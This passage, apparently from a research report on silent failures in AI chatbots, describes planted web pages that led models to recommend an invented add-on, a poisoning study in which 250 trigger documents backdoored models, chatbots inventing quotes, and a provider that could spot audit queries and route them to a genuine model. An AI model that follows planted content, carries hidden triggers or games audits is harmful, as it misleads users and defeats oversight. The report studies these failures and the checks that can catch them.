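|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as false or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
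| Planted | Recommended the invented add-on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude resisted every planted page, but it also tended to reject a real product. When the researchers changed four of the requests so that the add-on would only read information, Claude stopped denying that the product was real but still gave no useful answer in most cases. It did not distrust other developer tools in the same way, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

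GPT-5.4-mini's result is more surprising, because it had resisted more than 99% of the attacks in the main test. It searched little in that test, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training. That would protect a model on familiar subjects such as health insurance, but it would have only search results to rely on for a new add-on that its training data does not cover. In a wider test with three families of add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16.

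Instructions and second readings come after the planted page has reached the model. Chen and colleagues would prefer systems that trace where each claim came from and check whether agreeing sources are independent, but they did not test one. The sites posing as local news were registered eight minutes apart, which would have been a strong clue, but a model that is given only a title and an extract has no access to registration dates.

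### What 250 documents in the training data can do

DFRLab's warning about propaganda in training data cites an experiment with 250 documents, but that experiment concerns a different route. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added training documents in which a rare trigger phrase preceded random text. They wanted the models to work normally but write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

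The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 such documents, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. It did not work reliably with 100. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

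The experiment planted a reaction to a trigger phrase, not a false belief. The phrase was so rare that the training data contained almost nothing else about it. A false claim about the war in Ukraine would have to outweigh every accurate page on the subject, and there is no reason to think 250 documents would be enough. The researchers also did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complicated behavior.

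Common Crawl contains 40,000 Pravda pages, 160 times the number of documents in this experiment, but for the same reasons that comparison is of little use in predicting what a model will treat as true.

### From the laboratory to the open web

Gemini did better than ChatGPT in NPR's election test, although laboratory rates would have predicted a much worse result. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini models were the most easily misled and GPT models were among the most resistant. In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers and Gemini cited it in none.

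Differences in retrieval are the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same saved Google results, which included the planted pages. Outside the laboratory, each chatbot has its own search index and source ranking. If Google had removed the sites from its results, Gemini may never have received the planted pages, and its tendency to rely on such pages would not have mattered. Also, NPR counted links while the laboratory test counted recommendations, and the companies may have been running newer models by October.

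Chen and colleagues caution against reading their rates as predictions for the live web, but their results for Gemini 3 Flash can illustrate how much an attack's success depends on retrieval. Suppose someone publishes three pages that form a false consensus, and each has the same independent chance of reaching the model. This example uses the measured success rates of 39%, 55% and 77% when one, two or three pages reach the model, but the chances of retrieval are invented.

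| Chance that each page reaches the model | Chance that the answer recommends the target |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in the laboratory | 77% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.2% |

Real pages on one topic tend to appear or disappear together, so the true figures would differ. But the range is wide enough that a laboratory rate means little until someone also measures retrieval. The chance of retrieval can be close to 100% on an obscure subject, as Germain's story and the Kalamazoo Beacon suggest, and may be close to zero on a widely covered one.

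The supply of competing pages also depends on which sites allow AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The 60.0% figure overstates how much good material is missing from AI answers, because a publisher may bar only crawlers that collect training data and still allow search crawlers. But the difference favors planted pages, whose owners want AI systems to read them.

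Ordinary search results can mislead a model even when nobody intended them to. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent yes-or-no questions about risky medical treatments, with and without access to Google. When its answer shifted after searching, the agent usually became more willing to accept the treatment, often because it had found personal blogs. Laboratory comparisons that treat unaltered search results as harmless may therefore miss some of the harm.

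NPR's summer test of foreign propaganda was more reassuring. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rates as search engines linked to them, but the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The chatbots had apparently retrieved many of the same bad sources without presenting their claims as true, probably with the help of NewsGuard's refutations.

A company can also remove a planted page from its index once someone reports it. Laboratory tests rarely include this step, because they end when the system answers. OpenAI told NPR that it acts on reported problems, but NPR could not tell what OpenAI had done about the election sites. The five repeated answers that all cited the Kalamazoo Beacon came after that reply.

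## Why readers do not notice

A company can remove a planted page or repair a server once it knows about the problem, but ordinary readers seldom report one. Tracking firms, researchers and heavy users found most of the faults in the cases so far, even though AI answers have a large audience. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a Reuters Institute survey in nine countries in which 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI search answer in the previous week. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers.

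When the survey asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time has little reason to spend that time checking its answers.

### No correct copy for comparison

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they have nothing to compare the answer with, unlike a bank customer who suspects a mistake on a statement and can check it against the receipts.

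*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives examples of errors that range from obvious to very hard to notice. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Most people would notice that error, but far fewer would notice Perplexity's claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The journalists who found these errors could check the answers against their own reporting.

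Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users the posts that software had selected for their News Feed beside everything their friends had posted, a comparison users normally lack. More than half had not known that software filtered the feed. The sample was small, and more people probably know about ranked feeds today. But a user who knows that software selects the posts still can't tell which ones it left out.

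Answers also disappear. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a paper on online influence, uses the term "ephemeral content" for material that people see briefly and that leaves no record. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, detailed browsing logs showed which Google searches 900 Americans had made in March 2025, but not which AI summaries they had seen. The researchers had to run the searches again in April and acknowledged that a summary can change over time.

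### Different answers to the same question

Readers who compare answers may still miss a fault, because a chatbot that is working normally also gives different people different answers. It picks its words with some randomness, adapts its background queries to the user and searches a web that keeps changing. SciTechDaily reports that ChatGPT's answers changed when Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked it the same question ten times. If two coworkers get conflicting answers about a tax deadline, a new fault is possible but usually not the most likely explanation.

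*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, followed this variation for longer. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. They found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. The variation is therefore smaller than the title suggests, but most people ask a question only once, and someone who asked on the wrong day would have no reason to ask again on the next.

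Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because answers that depend on the same bad source will agree and still be wrong. Six of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit repeated the same false story about Truth Social, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in all five of its answers to one election question.

### What an answer leaves out

Readers can check a false sentence, but when a chatbot drops a source or a caveat, every sentence that remains may be true. Full Fact found that several models gave a single answer for the whole UK on questions where the rules differ between its four nations. A reader in Scotland could follow such an answer without learning that it applied only in England. In the broadcasters' study, journalists found significant problems with missing context in 14% of answers. Readers can notice missing context only if they already know what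 should be there. A missing Reddit link is just as hard to notice in a single answer.

The best-known experiments on skewed selection were published in 2015, before today's chatbots. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five randomized experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Participants said which candidate they preferred, used a search engine whose ranking favored one candidate, and then stated their preference again. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, the biased results shifted the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters without their knowledge.

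*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that only 8.6% of the more than 2,000 participants in the experiment covering all 50 US states recognized the bias. On average, they moved further toward the favored candidate than the participants who had not recognized it, which shows that noticing a bias does not guarantee resisting it. The result doesn't prove that awareness makes people easier to influence, because the experimenters did not decide at random who would notice, and the people who did may have read the biased pages more closely.

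The size of the effect is a poor guide to real elections because the 80% applies only to some demographic groups, the participants were undecided, and the experimenters had arranged the results to favor one candidate. Researchers have repeated the experiment many times with similar results, but much of that work belongs to the original series, which reached its 13th study with *The Multiple Platforms Effect*. For silent failures, the low share of participants who noticed the bias is more relevant than the number of votes that shifted. The participants could see the whole list of results, while a chatbot's user sees only the sources it cites.

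### Fluent prose and a familiar layout

Chatbots used to give one visible sign of trouble by declining to answer. In NewsGuard's audits, which EBU cites, they left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 but none a year later, as they began to search the web. In the broadcasters' study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Researchers at OpenAI attribute this partly to how developers train and score models, which rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

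A faulty answer also keeps the format of a good one. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer had a section headed "Key Quotes" with numbered sources. One of the two quotes, from the city council, did not appear in the cited sources and seems to be invented. Perplexity had reworded the other, from the head of the union. Readers could not see either problem from the format, because quotation marks look the same around real and invented words. Journalists found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained quotes.

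Some answers may even lead a reader to dismiss a justified doubt. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. A person who only half remembered the story might well have believed Gemini.

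According to the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they either overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgment better than their own. The first reason applies only when there are signs to overlook. The Thai words in Claude's English answers were such a sign, but when another fault made Claude drop the most probable word, the sentence could still be fluent.

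The broadcasters' complaints about confident tone are the opinions of journalists, who did not test whether readers believe a confident answer more readily than a hesitant one.

### Ordinary errors hide new ones

The study by the EBU and the BBC is also one of the largest measurements of how often chatbots get the news wrong under normal conditions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common significant problems, affecting 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources at all. Accuracy problems were significant in 20% of answers.

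| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the average considerably. The four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. The questions also came with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add, and broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots treat their work. The models have also changed since the test. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% in this one.

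More recent tests still find many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Chatbots did better in NPR's summer test of foreign propaganda, but they still failed to clearly debunk about a quarter of the false stories.

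Ordinary errors can also look the same as those caused by a silent failure. Outdated information was one of the most common problems in the broadcasters' study. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, and Copilot answered a question about Portugal's parliamentary election with the 2024 results, ignoring the election held a month before the question. Some outdated answers relied on old sources, and in others the chatbot misreported a current source. A frozen encyclopedia would add errors of the same kind, and readers would have no reason to suspect a new cause.

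An increase in errors is harder to see when ordinary errors are already common. In an invented example, a reader sees 20 answers a week and recognizes every significant problem in them. A new fault then raises the error rate by ten percentage points.

| | Service with few ordinary errors | Service with many |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a problem, normally | 1% | 45% |
| Share during the fault | 11% | 55% |
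| Problems to expect in 20 answers, normally | 0.2 | 9 |
| Problems to expect during the fault | 2.2 | 11 |
| Number at which the reader becomes suspicious | 2 | 14 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance of suspicion in a week with the fault | 66% | 13% |

The fault is equally large in both columns, and the reader raises about as many false alarms in each. On the more reliable service, the reader would probably become suspicious within a week or two. On the less reliable one, a typical week with the fault brings 11 problems, which is well within the normal range. Real readers would do worse, because they don't recognize every problem and can find many sourcing errors only by opening the links.

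### Links that few people open

Few people open the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew's data covered 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
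| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and many such questions need only a short answer. Pew Research Center also collected no more than three links from each summary, so it could have missed some clicks. An earlier experiment supports the idea that a ready-made answer discourages further reading. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* compared two groups of about 210 people who used a search engine to learn about political candidates. The group that saw an answer box above the search results opened 3.35 results on average, while the other group opened 4.25.

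In surveys, people report clicking far more often than Pew's logs recorded. The Reuters Institute asked about AI search answers in its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and Reeves (2026) gives a figure for ChatGPT in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Press Gazette and The Decoder both report results from the *Digital News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news habits.

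| Source of the figure | Who says they click through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | People who see AI search answers, always or often | About 33% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users | About 25% |
| Press Gazette | People who use chatbots for news, always or often | 42% |
| The Decoder | All respondents in 27 countries and regions, always or often | 4% |

The last two figures are consistent if about one in ten respondents uses chatbots for news. The gap between these surveys and Pew's 1% is harder to explain. Pew counted visits, and most of those may have been for trivial questions, while the surveys asked people to describe their habits. People may also overestimate how carefully they read.

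Even if only 1% of readers open a source, that can be enough to catch an error when the audience is large. If a million people saw the same wrong summary, about 10,000 would open a source, and a few might report the mistake. This helps little when a fault affects a small group of users or produces a different error each time.

Links may also reassure people who never open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that connected trust in AI answers with the news brands they cite. If a familiar name increases trust, it will do so even when the linked page doesn't support the claim, and nearly a third of the answers in the broadcasters' test had a significant sourcing problem. But a survey of trust can't establish whether links make readers careless. An experimenter would have to show the same wrong answer to comparable groups,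 with and without links, and compare how many readers in each group spot the error. Warning labels need the same test, since a label that appears on every answer doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones.

### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Readers who do notice something odd often blame the wrong thing. Participants in Eslami and Rickman's study frequently thought that friends had chosen to hide posts from them, when Facebook's software had left the posts out. The remark in the study's title suggests that a user could also take missing posts as a sign that a friendship wasn't close. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports interviews with 40 Facebook users and describes ten "folk theories" about how the feed chose its posts, some of them unexpected.

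Readers can blame news organizations for a chatbot's mistakes in the same way. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. A reader who spots such an error might therefore complain to a broadcaster that had reported the story correctly, and the AI company would not learn of the error.

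A reader who notices an error in a chatbot's answer and opens the cited page can narrow down the cause only a little. For example, the chatbot might say that a minister who left office in the spring is still in the job.

| Cause of the error | What the reader probably finds |
|---|---|
| The model relied on its training data | No link, or a page that doesn't support the claim |
| The chatbot used an old stored copy of the page | The new minister's name |
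| The model misread a current page | The new minister's name |
| The website stopped updating | The old minister's name |
| Someone planted the claim | The old minister's name |

The reader can't tell from the page alone whether an error came from an old stored copy, a misreading, a neglected website or a planted claim. These causes have very different remedies, and the chatbot company would need its own records to choose among them.

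Claude's users were right in August 2025 that some answers had become worse, but they could not have known that Anthropic's systems had three separate faults. A developer who received another Cloudflare customer's text would probably have assumed the model had made it up. A complaint with the wrong diagnosis can still be useful if the company investigates it rather than dismissing it as another ordinary error.

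### Readers who do notice

The people who caught faults in these cases usually had their own records to check against. ChatGPT's users in 2023 had their past chats, the Grokipedia contributor who complained in June had the dates of his edits, and Stella Laurenzo had thousands of Claude Code sessions. The broadcasters' journalists and Full Fact's staff could compare the chatbots' answers with their own published work.

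Frequent use without such a record may not help much. Which?, the British consumer organization, surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About half of those who used AI trusted the information it gave them to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. People who trust AI probably use it more, so the survey doesn't prove that regular use makes anyone less critical. But it provides no evidence that heavy users in general are cautious. Programmers may be an exception because a bad answer can stop their code from working.

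The general public trusts chatbots less than chatbot users do. In the *Digital News Report 2026*, according to Press Gazette, a fifth of respondents worldwide and 6% in the UK said they trusted chatbots' answers. Responses depend heavily on how the question is worded. In another BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. People who distrust chatbots are also unlikely to expose their faults if they seldom use them.

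Some users check AI answers, and they seem to check more when a mistake could hurt them. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that many people verify AI answers on subjects such as health and politics. The Decoder reports that chatbot users who click through are also more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying a fact (44%) or checking the source (43%). Users would therefore be more likely to discover a silent failure in an answer about a drug's side effects than in one about a dishwasher. Awareness can also last, as it did for Eslami and Rickman's participants, who used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it after learning how it filtered their feeds.

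Publishing a correction doesn't always remove an error from chatbots' later answers. In an analysis from August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subjects.

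## Checks and disclosure rules that could reveal these failures

Readers see one answer at a time, but the company that runs a chatbot can monitor all of its answers, and outside testers can ask it the same question thousands of times. Each check catches some silent failures and misses others.

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of incoming data | Grokipedia's halt, from the date of its newest decision | The Kalamazoo Beacon's one-sided stories |
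| Known-answer tests | Claude's misrouted requests | The GLM-5.3 leak, unless a test prompt was long enough |
| Fixed versions of models and libraries | An unannounced change of model | The redis-py bug, which was already in the library |
| Monitoring of citation shares | Reddit's fall in ChatGPT | Grokipedia's halt |
| Isolation tests | ChatGPT's leak in 2023, if the testers also cancelled requests | Claude's worse answers |

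### Checks on incoming data

Data validation means testing data before the system uses it. The simplest tests check whether fields are missing, values have shifted suddenly, or the newest item is too old.

A test for missing fields has to run before the software fills the gaps. In the invented example of a news ranking whose reliability feed failed, the software replaced every missing rating with zero, which is a valid number. A rule that rejects any delivery with more than 5% of its ratings missing would have kept the previous ratings in use. Once the zeros are in place, testing each rating separately finds nothing wrong, but testing the whole set reveals the problem, because real ratings are never all the same. A test of the whole set would also have flagged Cloudflare's bot scores in November 2025, when the old software gave every visitor a score of zero.

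Tests for sudden shifts depend on the point of comparison. Suppose an alarm goes off when a source supplies at least 20% fewer pages than the day before. A source that loses 5% of its pages every day for 30 days never triggers the alarm, although it ends up supplying 79% fewer pages. If the company compares each day with a fixed starting level, the alarm goes off on the fifth day. But fixed levels go out of date, and then ordinary growth or a holiday can cause false alarms.

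The best test for a frozen source is the age of its newest item. After the halt, readers were still sending Grokipedia about 31 suggestions a day. If decisions normally arrived independently at that rate, the chance of a day with none would be far below one in a trillion. Real suggestions come in bursts, so a cautious operator might wait a week before raising an alarm, but even that would have revealed the halt in early May. The test has to cover the whole site rather than just one article.

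Planted material passes all three tests easily. A Pravda article has a headline, a date and a body, and a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day always has recent ones.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test is a query with a fixed correct result, which the tester runs repeatedly on the live system. The best queries are those a healthy system almost never gets wrong, such as a simple sum. For a chatbot with web search, the tester can publish a page with a made-up fact, ask the chatbot for it, change the page and measure how long the chatbot keeps giving the old version.

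If a fault spoils a share *p* of answers at random, the chance that at least one of *n* tests reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, when a fault hits 0.8% of requests and always spoils the answer, running 300 tests a day gives a 91% chance (1 − 0.992³⁰⁰) of revealing it on the first day and a 99% chance within two days.

| Fault | Share of test answers it spoils | Chance that 300 tests reveal it |
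|---|---|---|
| Hits 0.8% of requests and always spoils the answer | 0.8% | 91% |
| Hits 0.8% of requests and spoils 30% of those answers | 0.24% | 51% |
| Hits 0.03% of requests and always spoils the answer | 0.03% | 9% |
| Hits only prompts of more than 681,280 tokens | 0% | 0% |

These tests need far fewer answers than the comparison of failure rates worked out for Claude's servers, because a healthy system almost never fails them. However, a faulty system may still answer easy questions correctly while failing hard ones. A model on a badly configured server might still add two numbers correctly while writing worse code.

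The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If routing is completely sticky and the tester sends all 300 queries in one session, they all go to the same server, and the chance of catching the first fault in the table drops from 91% to 0.8%. Sending the queries in 300 separate sessions restores the 91% chance.

In the last row, running more ordinary tests doesn't change the result, because none of them contains the trigger, an extremely long prompt. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, a 700,000-token prompt costs $2.10, so an operator could afford to run one every day. Thinking of the trigger in advance is harder. A reasonable list of conditions to test would start with the company's own limits (the longest prompt, the most simultaneous requests, the time after which a request expires) and include cancelled requests and every type of processor.

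### The cost of false alarms

Even an easy test sometimes fails on a healthy system, perhaps because the model words its answer in a way the scoring program doesn't recognize. If this happens once in 1,000 tests and the operator runs 300 tests a day, at least one will fail on about a quarter of days. The operator can wait for two or three failures before raising the alarm, but will then take longer to notice a real fault, such as the one that always spoils 0.8% of answers.

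| Alarm goes off after | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the fault in one day | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failed test in a day | About 95 | 93% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 failed tests | About 13 | 75% | 98% |
| 3 failed tests | About 1 | 51% | 88% |

If an engineer needs two hours to investigate each false alarm, false alarms take up about 190 hours a year under the first rule and fewer than three under the third. Engineers working under the first rule also learn to expect alarms to be false. The second or third rule is probably the better choice for a fault that makes some answers slightly worse, but the first is justified for a leak of private data.

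### Fixed versions and unannounced changes

A developer can ask for a dated version of a model and keep using one version of a software library until someone has tested the next. This prevents some unexpected changes, but a library that isn't updated also keeps its bugs. Older branches of SGLang, for example, never received the fixes for its cache faults. With a hosted model, the developer has to trust that the company's version label is accurate.

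*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measures how far that trust is justified. The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where programs can reach a model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). These numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing is wrong, so the researchers compared averages over 24 readings.

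The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which developers might expect to stay the same because their weights are published. The researchers detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

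The method takes little enough compute to run all the time. The researchers compared it with two other methods on small open models they had deliberately altered. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Test | Accuracy | Cost of hourly testing for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
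| Log probabilities of one token | 92% | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 67% | $146 |

An earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

False alarms were the main difficulty here too. The endpoints were tracked for a combined 42.8 years, which allows about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged a change only when the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. That threshold must have hidden many smaller changes, and nobody can tell how many without the providers' records.

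Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. When asked repeatedly at the lowest temperature, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The researchers found such prompts on up to 78% of 131 endpoints.

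In a separate trial that began earlier, they tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using up to five prompts with three tries each, and found lasting changes on eight. With only three tries, an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens gives the same one every time in 25% of tests, and so can look changed. With five independent prompts like this, at least one would look changed on 76% of days, but all five on only 0.1%. The researchers averaged the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

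Both methods are suited to detecting changes that affect every request, and would probably have missed the early weeks of Claude's routing fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a daily sample of fifteen has only an 11% chance of including an affected one, and a single odd reply barely changes the average. Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better or worse.

A dishonest provider could also recognize an "x" sent every hour as a test and route it to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries avoid recognizable patterns. But the test compares the service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own machine, so outsiders can't use it for a model whose weights are secret.

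### Counting citations

Outsiders can monitor citation shares, and this monitoring has already detected one large change, the fall in Reddit's share. But the more sites a monitor follows, the more false alarms it raises. If it followed 1,000 sites and raised an alarm whenever a site's share moved three standard deviations from its usual level, chance alone would produce about 2.7 alarms a day, even if the shares varied according to a normal distribution. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would reduce this to about one false alarm every five years. Reddit's fall would still have triggered an alarm, because it was more than six standard deviations even if we assume that links were heavily clustered.

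A frozen source can keep its share of citations, because chatbots may go on citing its old text at the usual rate. Planted pages are also hard to catch this way, because they do best on obscure questions, which a tracker's standard prompts are unlikely to include. To find the cause of a change, the tracker needs a comparison that the suspected cause can't affect, as Brandlight had with its frozen engine.

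### Isolation tests

An isolation test automates the search for planted markers. A company can create, say, 1,000 artificial accounts on separate servers, each with its own random string in every kind of data the service stores, including chat titles, prompts and billing addresses. A program then searches every reply for a string that belongs to another account. One match is enough to reveal a leak between accounts, and false alarms are almost impossible because the strings are random.

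The rarer the fault, the more replies a tester needs to check. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that misdirects a share *p* of replies, the tester needs about 3/*p* replies. A fault that misdirects one reply in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 replies, which a test system can produce quickly, but the one-in-a-billion mistake that Cloudflare's engineers worried about takes about three billion. Catching faults that rare requires a check on every live request, such as OpenAI's check that data from Redis belongs to the user who asked for it.

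The test also has to reproduce the conditions of the leak. For ChatGPT, that meant cancelling requests halfway, and for Cloudflare, it meant sending an over-long prompt after other accounts had filled the memory. Both systems would have passed an isolation test that used only short, completed requests.

### Records of sources

A record of the sources behind each answer makes the alarms from other checks much more useful, though it doesn't raise an alarm itself. It would contain the background queries, the address and date of every stored copy, the extracts the model received, and the versions of the model and serving software.

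When a chatbot names a minister who has left office, a record of the pages retrieved for that answer shows whether the model received an old copy of a page or misread a current one. Once someone exposes a network of planted sites, the company can also use these records to find which answers used those sites, then correct the answers or tell the users. Without records, it can remove the sites but can't identify the earlier answers that people may have relied on.

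A record shows what the model received but not which extract influenced the answer, which already makes it hard to tell whether Reddit threads that ChatGPT didn't cite affected its answers. The record must also be protected from being rewritten by later software. Grokipedia kept a log, but its software changed acceptances to rejections.

Storage is manageable. A service that gives a billion answers a day and keeps two kilobytes about each would collect two terabytes a day, or 180 terabytes over 90 days. Privacy is harder, because background queries can reveal a user's illness or debts, and stored queries can leak. A company could delete the records after a few months, or keep the list of sources apart from the user's identity, but it would then be harder to notify users.

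### When a company has to report a leak

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), imposes the clearest duty to report a silent failure. The duty applies to personal data breaches, which include accidental disclosure to the wrong person. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the duties grow with the risk.

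| Situation | Duty |
|---|---|
| Any personal data breach | The company documents the facts, the effects and its response (Article 33) |
| A risk to people's rights and freedoms | It also notifies the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible (Article 33) |
| A high risk | It also tells the people affected (Article 34) |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the company becomes aware of it. GLM-5.3 had been leaking for 12 days when Gadi Evron reported it to Cloudflare, and the deadline does not shorten that kind of delay. For silent failures, the reporting rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the checks that reveal them.

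The law also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. A developer who sends customers' messages to a hosted model is usually the controller, and the host is the processor. A processor must tell the controller about any breach "without undue delay", however low the risk. If the text that leaked from GLM-5.3 included personal data under the GDPR, Cloudflare would probably have had to tell the affected developers, who would then have had to judge the risk to their customers.

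Such notices don't have to reveal a security flaw to the public. The first notice goes to a business customer or an authority, and the company can supply details in phases. If contacting every affected person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34 allows a public announcement instead.

The EU may loosen these rules. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains that organisations would have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. A fault that showed a stranger a few chat titles might not meet that threshold, and the authority would miss an early sign of a wider problem.

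The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states want national reporting portals instead of a single European one. Talks can begin only after Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

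### Ranking and the Digital Services Act

No comparable duty covers a change in ranking. The closest is Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of the systems that recommend content, and any options for users to change them. This covers Facebook's feed. But Article 27 refers to platforms, and the Act treats search engines as a separate category, so it is doubtful that the article covers ChatGPT's search.

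The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a label for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights.

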